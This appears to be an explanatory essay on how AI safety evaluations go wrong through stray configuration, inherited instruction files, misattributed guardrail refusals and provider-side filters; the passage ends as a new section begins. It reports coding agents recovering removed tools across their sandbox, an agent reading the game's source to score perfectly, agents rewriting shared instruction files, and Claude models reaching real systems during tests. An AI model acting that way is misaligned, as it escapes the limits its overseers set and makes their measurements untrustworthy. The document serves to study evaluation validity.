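The correction greatly changed one of the study's main results, the share of money spent on runs that did not finish the job. Counting the faulty run as a failure put this share above 40% for the MCP arm. After the correction it was 12.9%, against 2.2% for the command-line arm. Three of 19 runs failed in each arm after the correction, so the MCP arm would have had only one more failure before it. But the faulty run was the most expensive in its arm and accounted for a quarter of the arm's spending.

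Alier Forment and colleagues advise reading the corrected value to only one significant figure. Even that may be too precise, because the remaining gap between the arms comes from six failed runs. The three MCP failures cost 41 cents in total, and the three command-line failures cost 6 cents.

Another of their errors lowered every completion score without favouring either arm. The checking code required each pull request to match a particular issue number, but the routine that reset the repository assigned a new number before every run, so no run could pass. The researchers dropped the requirement.

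Rerunning with the same file would not have revealed the credential error, because every run would have sent the same useless text. Alier Forment and colleagues recommend separating failures of the thing under test from failures of the apparatus, and rerunning the apparatus failures. This is good advice, but it directs attention to runs that fail. A misconfigured run that succeeds is less likely to be checked again, and in a safety study it may be the run with the best score.

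The guardrail from the first section, which cuts attack success from 60% to 20%, might be a remote service that the harness calls with an API key. If the harness sends the key's name instead of its value, the service refuses every call. The result then depends on how the harness handles requests the guardrail has not checked.

| Guardrail calls | Harness's response | Attack success, treatment arm | Apparent effect |
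|---|---|---|---|
| work | follows the guardrail's decision | 20% | −40 points |
| fail | lets every request through | 60% | none |
| fail | blocks every request | 0% | −60 points |

The fault in the last row is the most likely to reach publication, because the guardrail appears perfect. Testing a few harmless requests would expose it, since the harness would block those too.

### How evaluation tools combine their settings

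Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can read options from a `.env` file, a text file of environment variables that the tool loads when it starts. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* gives this order of precedence, from weakest to strongest:

1. the definition of the task in code
2. changes made in code with the function `task_with()`
3. a `.env` file
4. an environment variable already set in the session
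5. a flag on the command line, or an argument to the function `eval()`

Settings in the researcher's own task code have the lowest priority. If the code sets the temperature (which controls how random the model's replies are) to 0.5 but the session has `INSPECT_EVAL_TEMPERATURE=0.0`, the model runs at 0.0.

According to UK AISI's *Options*, every Inspect command-line option also has an environment variable, usually named `INSPECT_EVAL_` followed by the name of the option. Inspect looks for a `.env` file in the current folder and, if there is none, in the folders above it. UK AISI advises users never to put these files under version control, because they nearly always contain secret keys or paths specific to one machine. This is good security practice, but it leaves any settings in the `.env` file out of the code that researchers publish.

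Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of a safety system prompt. A month ago, for another project, she saved this file as `.env` in her main `evals` folder:

```
INSPECT_EVAL_MODEL=openai/gpt-6-luna
INSPECT_EVAL_SYSTEM_MESSAGE="Refuse any request that could cause harm."
```

She now runs the two arms from a new subfolder that has no `.env` file of its own, the treatment arm first:

```
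inspect eval harmful_requests.py --system-message "Put safety first."
inspect eval harmful_requests.py
```

In the treatment arm, the flag overrides the old message. The control arm has no flag, so Inspect reads the old message from the `.env` file in the parent folder. Both arms therefore have a safety prompt, and if the two prompts work equally well, the measured difference is about zero. Clearing the system message with `task_with()` would not help, because the `.env` file takes precedence over it.

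The example is hypothetical. There seems to be no well-known published case of a leftover variable spoiling a safety ablation this way, though a dedicated search might find one.

Other Inspect options could cause similar trouble:

- **Tool approval.** An approval policy decides which of an agent's actions may go ahead. By the naming rule, `INSPECT_EVAL_APPROVAL` would set one. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains that a policy set for the whole evaluation overrides the task's own, and that Inspect rejects any tool call the policy does not cover. A leftover policy that covers only shell commands would therefore block every other tool in the control arm, and the agent might look safe because it could not act.
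- **Fallback models.** The option `--fallback-models`, which UK AISI's *inspect eval* lists for Anthropic's models, names other models to try when the first model's safety classifiers refuse a request. If a leftover variable sets it, some of the replies come from a different model, and the first model's refusals may not appear in the score.
- **Reasoning.** Another option, `--extra-body`, adds fields to each request, and UK AISI's example of such a field is the switch that turns reasoning on in a chat template. A variable could therefore reproduce the error in the Greek study.

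The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, has a simpler order of precedence. Command-line flags override the configuration file, which overrides the built-in defaults (*Evaluation Config*). The code ignores any flag the user did not supply, so if the configuration file contains a `system_instruction`, leaving out the corresponding flag in the control arm does not remove it. The harness prints the combined settings whenever it loads a configuration file, so a careful user could notice the instruction there.

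Stray environment variables are less of a danger here, because none of the four listed in EleutherAI's *Installation* sets a prompt or a safety option. They set the logging level, the folder for saved model responses, a local dataset folder, and an access token. The dataset folder could still change the test, because the harness checks it for copies of the questions before downloading them.

The more serious hidden default in this harness is `apply_chat_template`, which is off unless the user turns it on. Without it, a chat model receives plain text with no turn markers and none of the system text its template would add. Qwen 2.5's default system prompt is in its template, so the model receives that prompt only when the flag is on.

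Reading the `.env` file is not enough to establish which settings a run used. Promptfoo and DeepEval, two other evaluation tools, also load such files automatically, and both give priority to values already set in the session (Promptfoo's *Command line* and DeepEval's *Environment Variables* describe the rules). DeepEval can read up to three files, with later ones overriding earlier ones.

A variable can also remove safety instructions. In Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, the variable `GEMINI_SYSTEM_MD` replaces the entire built-in system prompt, including its safety rules, with the user's own file. Google's *System Prompt Override (GEMINI_SYSTEM_MD)* recommends exporting the original first so that users can review those rules. If the variable is set to 1, the program reads a file from the current project folder, so the same setting can produce different prompts in different folders. If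 a researcher leaves the variable set while testing a guardrail, both arms lose the built-in rules, which can make the guardrail look more effective than it is.

Gemini CLI shows a small symbol on screen while the replacement is active, but no one might be watching during an automated run. It also stops with an error if the replacement file is missing. A similar check for unexpanded variables would have stopped the faulty Claude Code run before it started.

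## Control agents that recovered the removed tools: the Kepler ablation

The faults in the Greek and GitHub studies existed before the runs began. A coding agent can also undo an ablation during a run, because it can search the disk, copy files and execute them. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which every control agent did this.

Kepler is an open-source harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The agent sees the state of a game and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and goal. Scores go up to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent solves and how few moves it needs compared with a human. Kepler gives the agent a method and five tools. Following the method, the agent writes a program that simulates the game, tests it against all the moves so far, and searches for a plan inside the simulation. It then plays the plan through a tool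 that compares each result with the simulation's prediction, if there is one, and cancels the rest of the plan when they differ.

To measure how much the method adds, Wu ran the same model on the same games without it. The control workspaces contained only a tool for viewing the game and a bare tool for making moves. But the workspaces were folders inside Kepler's repository, so the removed tools were still on the same disk.

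All six control agents found the removed tools. Three copied the tools into their workspaces, and the other three wrote short wrappers that ran the originals in place. Each agent made between 92 and 9,148 calls to Kepler's tools, and every control workspace ended up with a simulation program of the kind Kepler specifies.

Wu had already published the conclusion that "the harness's net advantage is roughly zero", but withdrew it along with everything else drawn from the comparison. Because every control agent used the tools, the dilution formula gives zero however good the harness is. No agent went without the tools, so the comparison has no control, even if an agent with 92 calls counts as barely treated.

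The result did not look odd, because adding tools or rules to an agent often doesn't help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a run in which a plain agent beat one with retrieval tools on both score and score per dollar. Kepler's average had dropped by 3.77 points when Wu added stricter rules at an earlier stage. A count of tool calls in the control arm would have exposed the fault, because it should have been zero. An audit script now flags six of the 330 runs in Wu's local archive, and all six are these controls.

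### What a valid control would measure

Wu has not completed a valid ablation, so we don't yet know how much Kepler contributes. Results from other systems give a rough idea of what a valid ablation might show. By Wu's account, the developer Jeremy Berman got 96.2 on the first attempt from ordinary Claude Code with an 11-line prompt, but only 73.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol with the same minimal set-up. Kepler scored 100 with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

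| | 11-line prompt | Kepler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 96.2 | 100 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 95.97 | 22.3 |

These differences are not estimates of Kepler's effect, because the two projects followed different protocols and Wu developed Kepler on the same 25 games that produced its scores. The differences do suggest that "roughly zero" might be nearly right for Claude and badly wrong for GPT. With a baseline of 96, no harness could add more than four points, just as a guardrail can add little to a model that already refuses most requests.

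Even if a proper barrier kept it from Kepler's files, a capable control agent might write its own simulator and planner. That would be legitimate, because someone without Kepler could also write these tools but could not copy Kepler's files. A valid ablation would therefore measure the value of having the tools ready-made, which could be small even if the method itself matters a great deal.

Kepler's planner shows how easily agents replace a missing tool. The supplied search program crashed every time an agent called it, and the bug went unfixed for five rounds of experiments. The agents quietly wrote replacements, and scores stayed high. If Wu had ablated the planner during that period, the results would have shown no effect, because neither arm would have been given a working planner.

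Another feature was supposed to let an agent restart a game it had won and replay it more efficiently, but an earlier check blocked every restart. The average score rose by 2.5 points in the stage that introduced the feature, but as Jarmak writes, "A component that never executes cannot explain the result." Kepler's tests now run every supplied tool, which would catch the planner bug, but they might miss a feature that works when tested and is blocked by another part of the program during actual runs.

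### A perfect score from reading the source

One agent that did have the harness looked around its folder and read all 2,172 lines of source code for the game it was playing. It scored 100 without building a simulation. Its record looked better than that of an honest run, with fewer moves and no failed predictions, and Wu had already used it as a leading example of the harness's success. The score fell to 46.91 in a clean rerun, and Wu voided the original.

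We can't tell how much of the 53-point difference came from the source code, because the comparison is between two single runs and scores on individual games vary a lot. With GPT-5.6 Sol, rerunning a game under an unchanged configuration moved the score from 47.6 to 100. The first run is invalid regardless of how much the leak affected its score.

The two leaks also biased the evidence in opposite directions. Access to the game's source made the harness look better than it was, while access to the harness's tools improved the control arm's performance and hid any benefit from the harness. A researcher who knows only that the agents could read too much of the disk can't tell in which direction the result is biased.

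Agents can change shared files as well as read them. Kepler's method is written in `AGENTS.md`, a file that many coding agents load as instructions when they start. In one campaign with GPT, the agents in all 26 workspaces rewrote their own copies of the file, cutting each from 14,844 bytes to about 14,092, mostly by deleting articles and other small words. Two of the rewrites also changed the copy at the root of the repository, and Wu caught and reverted those changes.

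No rule prohibited this, and losing 5% of the text may not have affected the games. The edits at the root are more worrying because other runs can inherit that file. If a team runs its treatment arm before its control arm, an unnoticed edit in between gives the two arms different instructions.

### Instructions and boundaries

Wu concluded that both leaks happened because the safeguard was "an instruction and a file-placement policy rather than a boundary". Instructions and file placement affect what an agent is likely to use, while a boundary makes any attempt to access restricted files fail. Wu holds that a valid ablation must block the control agents from reading the treatment's tools, earlier solutions and the game's source, and must include tests confirming that the block works.

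Researchers can also test a boundary before the experiment by trying to open a forbidden file. With an instruction, they can check whether the agent complied only afterwards, and only if the logs recorded the relevant action. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for agent harnesses, treats a control run as invalid when its intervention was not applied or cannot be verified. Under that rule, none of Kepler's six controls would be valid.

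Kepler still lacks such a boundary. After the source-reading run, Wu moved the game files outside every workspace, so agents are less likely to find them by accident. But the agents can still read the rest of the disk, and the audit can flag only access that appears in the logs.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran into the same problem independently. They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex up to an hour each to write a program that matches noisy transcripts of Quran recitation to verses, and compared three runs of each agent. In one run, Codex worked in a git worktree, a second working copy that shares the repository's history, and used that history to read logs from an earlier study and the unfinished solution from a Claude run. Claude also twice saved notes for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory. No later run picked them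 up, but only because the team never reused a folder path.

Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and repeated them, giving each run a fresh copy of the repository with no shared history. They could not rule out similar reading in their earlier study, where all six runs had shared one history. The earlier study's main finding was that Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, largely memorised answers, while Claude's contained none. They argued that copying could not have produced this difference, since an agent that copied a Claude solution would have copied its lack of memorised answers too. This argument is fair for copying from Claude, but it does not address one Codex run copying from another. In that case, fewer than three independent runs would support the claim that Codex memorised answers every time.

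The researchers had not explicitly forbidden any of this behaviour, so the incidents show that agents use what they can reach when nobody has ruled it out, not that agents ignore prohibitions. Researchers can rule out only the routes they think of.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

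### What a "no safety instructions" arm inherits

The software that runs an agent may load extra instructions automatically. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads instruction files called `CLAUDE.md` from the folder in which it starts and from every folder above it. It also loads a personal file from the user's home folder and, if the organisation has installed one, a file that applies to everyone on the machine. It joins these files, so one in the workspace does not replace those higher up.

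Suppose a team wants to know whether written safety rules stop an agent from deleting data. The treatment workspace has a `CLAUDE.md` with the rules, and the team has several ways to make a control workspace without them:

| What the team does | What Claude Code may still load |
|---|---|
| deletes `CLAUDE.md` from the workspace | files in the folders above, the user's and organisation's files, saved notes |
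| also deletes `CLAUDE.md` from every folder above | an `AGENTS.md`, the user's and organisation's files, saved notes |
| moves the workspace to a new repository elsewhere | files in the folders above the new location, the user's and organisation's files |
| starts the program with the flag `--bare` | no `CLAUDE.md` files or saved notes, unless the team supplies them |

If control agents inherit a file with the same rules as the deleted one, the control arm still receives the treatment. An inherited file with different safety rules applies to both arms.

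The `AGENTS.md` in the second row is a recent source of contamination. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that Claude Code did not read this file. By November, Claude Code read it by default whenever there was no `CLAUDE.md` in the workspace or above it. Many repositories keep the same rules in both files to serve different agents. With a current version, deleting `CLAUDE.md` makes the agent load `AGENTS.md`, so a script that produced a clean control arm in June may now produce a treated one.

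Unlike Claude Code, Codex reads a personal file from the user's Codex folder, then files from the root of the project down to the current folder, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Giving the control workspace its own git repository therefore normally stops Codex, but not Claude Code, from reading instruction files in the folders above. Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, and it adds the nearest file last. A long file at the root of the project can thus leave no room for safety rules in the workspace, which makes the treatment arm faulty rather than the control arm.

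Saved notes can carry the treatment from one arm to the other. In local sessions, Claude Code by default lets the model write notes and loads the start of their index in each new conversation. Anthropic explains that all worktrees and subfolders of a git repository share the same notes. If a treatment run saves a note that the user wants confirmation before any deletion, a control run in the next folder can start with that note. The control arm would then become more contaminated as the experiment went on.

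Inherited settings can have a stronger effect than inherited text because some of them can block an action whatever the model decides. One example is a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as before the agent uses a tool. Anthropic warns that scripted runs load the same hooks, instructions and notes as interactive ones unless the user passes `--bare`. If a forgotten hook in the home folder blocked deletions, neither arm could delete anything, and the team might wrongly attribute this to the model's caution.

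Anthropic recommends `--bare` for scripts and plans to make it their default, which will change what existing scripts load. The flag also turns off hooks, skills and plugins, so a team that used it only in the control arm would remove much more than the safety rules. Both arms need the flag, with the rules supplied explicitly in the treatment arm. Supplying them with the flag that appends text to the system prompt would still change where they appear, because Claude Code normally delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message.

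A single inherited sentence can greatly change how a coding agent behaves. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026; Wenjing Wu, not Kepler's author) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the code in 4.2% of their choices. When the user's personal file contained one sentence giving the code precedence, they followed the code in 91.4%. That file is outside the project, so anyone who inspected or published only the project folder would miss it.

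Other inherited text may have very little effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted files that discouraged defensive checks. The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 points, with no consistent pattern. Neither experiment tested safety rules, so a team would have to measure the effect of its own inherited files.

Xu and Wu kept stray settings out of their own comparison by giving each condition a separate configuration folder. They also turned off Claude Code's saved notes and removed environment variables whose names begin with `CLAUDE`, `OPENAI` and similar prefixes before each run.

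Claude Code loads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there, so a list of the files loaded at the start of a run may be incomplete. Two runs in the same arm can end up with different instructions, depending on where each agent looks. Anthropic provides a hook that logs each instruction file as it loads, so a team can check the whole run.

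## Refusals credited to a guardrail that the model produced itself

When a chatbot with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked the request or the model declined it because of its own safety training. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so readers may credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model. Guardrail studies can separate them by counting the requests the guardrail blocked, which is as easy as counting the tool calls that would have exposed the fault in Kepler's control arm.

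Zhang and colleagues counted the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. In one test, they sent 100 harmful requests, as pictures of text, to InternVL3-8B, an open model that reads both text and images. The system refused all 100 with an image-reading guardrail in front of the model, and 91 with a text-only guardrail. These totals make the guardrails look similar, but the image-reading guardrail blocked 99 requests and the text-only guardrail blocked none, so all 91 refusals in the text-only setup came from the model itself.

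### Counting blocks and model refusals

The guardrails in this study check each request before it reaches the model. If a guardrail flags a request, the harness returns a fixed refusal message and never sends the request to the model. Otherwise, the model receives the request unchanged. No request can therefore count as both a guardrail block and a refusal by the model.

Researchers who run the guardrail know its fixed message, so they can count the blocks by searching the stored replies for that exact text. Searching for similar wording would also pick up some of the model's own refusals. A judge model then counts the refusals among the remaining replies. If there are $B$ blocks and $M$ model refusals, the guardrail's share is

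$$\text{share} = \frac{B}{B + M}.$$

Anyone who kept the replies from an old experiment can calculate this without collecting new ones. Outsiders have a harder time identifying the source of a refusal. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who inferred it from status codes, response times and writing style, with high but imperfect accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the share for WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B in three settings. In one, the harmful request was in a picture. In the other two, the attack disguised the request as a programming exercise or a logic problem. Each combination of model and disguise had 100 requests. In the first row below, the first figure in each pair is for InternVL3 and the second is for Pixtral.

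| What the guardrail reads | Blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a placeholder, because the request is in a picture | 0, 0 | 91, 36 | 0% | 8%, 60% | 7%, 59% |
| the disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 39–60% | 25–48% |
| the plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 39–60% | 1% |

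Zhang and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they argue that a results table would describe all three settings identically, since most papers would mention that the requests were in pictures. The second and third rows are much harder to tell apart because they use the same model, requests, disguise, guardrail and judge.

In the first setting, WildGuard cannot read pictures, and the harness removes them before calling it. It blocked none of the harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones presented in the same way, so its decisions did not depend on what was in the picture. Every run in the treatment arm was therefore in effect untreated, even though the guardrail was switched on. An attacker can also put a harmful request in a picture and send it to a deployed system, so this result reflects a real weakness of the guardrail.

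The second setting is what a deployed guardrail faces when an attacker disguises a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guardrail produces a minority of the refusals here, but this depends on what counts as a refusal. With the programming disguise, the judges also marked 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals and 14 of Pixtral's 35 as harmful, because the model declined and then partly answered. Without these, the guardrail's share rises to 57% for both models. The number of blocks is exact, but the share also depends on how the judge labels the responses.

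### Giving the guardrail the plain request

The third setting can't occur in a deployed system. The harness takes a plain harmful request from the benchmark and disguises it. In this setting, it gives the plain version to the guardrail and the disguised version to the model. A deployed guardrail would see only the disguised version, because that is all the attacker sends.

WildGuard blocked all 100 requests when they arrived as plain text, so the 98 blocks in the third row mostly measure how well it recognises plain requests. A paper would report them as protection against disguised ones. The guardrail appears to reduce attack success by 38 to 59 points, but the reduction is 9 to 20 points when it reads what the attacker sent.

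Zhang and colleagues found the largest error with ECSO, a defence for models that read images. ECSO lets the model answer, then asks it whether its answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the attached image in words and writes a new answer from that description instead of the image. Without an image, ECSO returns the first answer unchanged. To activate ECSO, they attached an irrelevant picture to each disguised request and measured how far attack success fell compared with sending the text alone.

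On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the programming disguise, attack success fell by 63 points, from 68% to 5%, when ECSO's later steps received the plain request. When those steps received the disguised request, attack success fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from a 13-point reduction to a 7-point increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

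The two figures came from different collection periods, so part of the gap could reflect changes in the hosted model. When Zhang and colleagues collected both versions again in a single campaign, the realistic reduction was 11 points, still not significant, and the gap between the versions was 49 points instead of 60. Both estimates of the correction are very large, but "from −63 to −3" is the larger. The error also doesn't always make the defence look better. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the logic disguise, ECSO did slightly better with the disguised request, with a reduction of 27 points against 24.

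The plain request can enter ECSO at three steps: the harm check, the image description and the final answer. Giving it to the harm check alone changed attack success by at most 4 points, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' preregistered prediction that this step would matter most. With the programming disguise, giving the plain request to the final-answer step alone cut attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. With the logic disguise, no single step made a significant difference.

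In the final step, the model answers a plain harmful request, which its safety training makes it likely to refuse. So at least part of ECSO's apparent benefit probably came from the model refusing a request the attacker never sent.

A third defence, SemanticSmooth, was unaffected. It rewords the disguised request several times and uses a vote to choose among the model's replies. The vote is the only step that can receive the plain request. With the programming disguise, attack success on InternVL3 fell from 57% to 2% or 3%, whether the vote received the plain or the disguised request. Zhang and colleagues also checked that the setting had taken effect. It changed 96 of 100 replies on InternVL3 and all 100 on Pixtral, but hardly changed how many were harmful. Without this manipulation check, a setting that did nothing could have produced the same result.

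### A single prompt field

Zhang and colleagues traced the error to how the software stores a request. The reference implementation builds every stage of the defence from a single prompt field. This works for plain requests, because the attacker sends the same text that appears in the benchmark. But a disguised attack involves both the original request and its disguised version, and one field can't hold both. A researcher who copies the reference code faithfully can therefore give the defence the plain request without noticing.

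Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other harnesses and a benchmark. MM-SafetyBench, a widely used collection of attacks that involve images, stores the plain request and the text sent to the model in neighbouring fields, with nothing to show which is which. One defence's code stores the plain request but never reads it. Another defence examines the model's reply instead of the request, so this error can't affect it. A third keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, which is the fix they recommend.

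The audit found no published result that this error had inflated. The only demonstrated case is in Zhang and colleagues' own ECSO measurements. The paper's abstract refers to the "same structural gap" across the audited code, a stronger claim than its detailed findings support. The audit shows that the mistake is easy to make, but gives no evidence that it is common.

### Replication and drift

Zhang and colleagues devised the share calculation after collecting the data they first applied it to, so they could have chosen an analysis that gave a striking answer. To guard against this, they registered two predictions, and both held when tested on 20 new combinations of model, disguise and guardrail setting. They then repeated the whole comparison of defences on InternVL3 and Pixtral in a second campaign. WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 disguised requests, while the models refused 33 to 45,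 and it blocked 98 when it received the plain requests.

Inflation is the difference in attack success between a defence that reads the disguised request and one that reads the plain request. In the replicate, it changed by a median of 3 points across 12 pairs. The largest change was for ECSO on one combination, where inflation fell from 23 points to 10. The ranking of the defences is therefore more reliable than any single ECSO figure.

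Zhang and colleagues had results from more than one day for 18 experimental conditions. Attack success varied by 0 to 10 points between days, with a median of 2. Drift of this size could explain WildGuard's 9-point benefit on InternVL3 with the programming disguise, but not a difference of 50 points.

The first attempt to measure drift gave some values of 43, 44 and 51 points, which turned out to come from comparing different experiments. Some runs had identical defence settings, but one of them also had a safety system message, which the harness stored with the task rather than the defence. Other runs shared a step name, but one put the request only in the picture and the other also put it in the text. A researcher who matched runs by defence settings alone would have reported a large, spurious change in the models.

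### The share does not measure harm prevented

A guardrail can produce most of a system's refusals and still prevent no harm. Llama Guard 3, another text-only guardrail, blocked 81 of 100 undisguised text requests. The model behind it made no difference to that count, but it made a great deal of difference to the benefit:

| Model | Blocks | Guardrail's share | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
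|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |

Without a guardrail, InternVL3 refuses 96 of these requests and Pixtral refuses 14. Although the shares are almost the same, only the control arm shows that one guardrail prevented 36 points of harm and the other prevented none.

WildGuard's results on disguised requests also test the overlap formula's independence assumption better than results from guardrails that catch nearly everything. Using WildGuard's block rate and the control arm's attack success, the formula predicts an average benefit of about 15 points. The measured average was 15 points in the first campaign and 19 in the replicate, so on average WildGuard and the models overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or slightly less. The individual results vary too much to show whether this holds for any one model and disguise.

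The same confusion can make a defence seem to cause more unnecessary refusals than it does. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no defence, refused 20% of harmless text requests. When Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant picture, it refused 79%, and adding ECSO raised this to 81%. Comparing the 81% with the original 20% would attribute 61 percentage points of unnecessary refusals to ECSO, which added only 2. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found that the rates of unnecessary refusal caused by two defences, PriorityGoal and Self-Reminder, varied widely across models and datasets. A defence's false refusal rate on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

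### Filters and routing on the provider's side

With a hosted model, the provider may add a third source of refusals. Zhang and colleagues encountered this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's content filter returned empty replies to 82–93% of prompts with the programming disguise, whichever defence was in use. Because an empty reply counts as a refusal, attack success was 0% even in the control arm, which had no added guardrail but was still subject to Anthropic's filter. No guardrail could have improved on that result. Zhang and colleagues excluded these results from their analysis of ECSO.

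Other provider-side measures are harder to notice than empty replies because they return a normal-looking answer from a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and users saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

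Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain which traces each case leaves:

| What happens to a flagged request | What the tester can see |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks it, with no fallback | a stop reason of `refusal`, which may name the classifier |
| Opus 4.8 answers instead | a marker in the reply, the name of the model that answered, and an entry in the usage record |
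| Later turns in the same conversation go straight to Opus 4.8 | no marker, but the model's name and the usage record both show the switch |
| Opus 4.8 takes over a streamed reply before any text appears | no marker during the stream, but the final message has the model's name and the usage record |

The model's own refusals have the same stop reason as the classifier's blocks. A category field identifies the classifier's blocks, but the details that contain this field can be missing, so a refusal without a category could have come from either source. Researchers can therefore separate the two only approximately, though they can separate the model's refusals from their own guardrail's blocks exactly.

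Turning the fallback on or off can change a score by a large amount. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In a safety test, turning the fallback on would add Opus 4.8's harmful replies to Fable 5's attack success rate, while leaving it off would count every block as a safe response.

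Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left no trace. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model was designed to give weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes the methods from the model's system card, Anthropic's published safety report. They included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Within about a day of the launch, after complaints from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

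Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, around 30% of their requests would have been affected. They may well send more than average, which would lower that percentage. Still, a team testing whether Fable 5 could build training software for AI models might have measured the weakened version without knowing it.

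Providers can also change a filter between the two arms of a study. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below its June score. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8.

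Other providers also route requests. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models for a single message and said that it would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Results from API tests may also not apply to the public product. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web versions of major commercial models moderated content more strictly than their APIs, without disclosing the difference.

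Documentation rarely shows which system a tester used. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documents of 13 providers and found none that let a reader fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use. Labelling has improved in some products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its apps now show a notice when they switch away from Opus 5 or 5.5 and label the reply with the model that wrote it.

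A treatment might trigger the provider's filter. Anthropic checks everything a Fable model reads, including files, saved memory and search results. If a team adds a file of safety rules that describes the cyberattacks it forbids, the filter could flag the treatment arm more often than the control arm. The provider's blocks would then look like an effect of the rules.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of Fable 5's safeguards would be to compare it with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. But at launch Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, so most outside researchers could not make this comparison.

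## A fall in safety scores caused by missing answer choices

Part of a defence received text that no attacker would have sent in the ECSO tests, but a stage of a system can also fail to receive text it needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that splits a task into several model calls. One scaffold lowered the average score by 7.3 percentage points, but it also stripped the answer choices from most of its calls, so the drop doesn't by itself show that delegation makes models less safe.

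### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras gave 2,617 test items to six models: three with open weights or from smaller developers (Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) and three from the largest American labs (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro). Each model answered every item in four ways. The control arm was a single direct call. In the ReAct arm, the model could reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator, and continue. In the multi-agent arm, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce arm, one call split the item into sub-questions, "worker" calls answered them separately, and a "reducer" call combined the answers.

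Higher scores mean safer behavior here, unlike with attack success rates. The last column shows how the map-reduce score differed from the direct score, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Items | Safe answer | Format | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | the truth, not a common misconception | multiple choice | −19.4 points |
| BBQ | 800 | what the passage supports, not a stereotype | multiple choice | −8.3 points |
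| Sycophancy | 500 | not the one that flatters the user's views | multiple choice | +0.2 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones | free text | +6.7 points |

Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and published a list of departures from the plan, such as a different statistical model and the addition of Mistral. Exclusions left 60,112 of the 62,808 answers. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the free-text answers after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them.

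Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce, which is about one extra failure for every 14 items. The 95% interval for the fall is 6.4 to 8.1 points, so it is not noise. The change varied widely between models. Scores fell by about 15 points for both Opus and DeepSeek and by six or seven for GPT-5.2 and Mistral, but rose slightly for Gemini and Llama 4. Opus also helped to build the test software, which is a conflict of interest, but the overall fall is still 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

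### Where the options went

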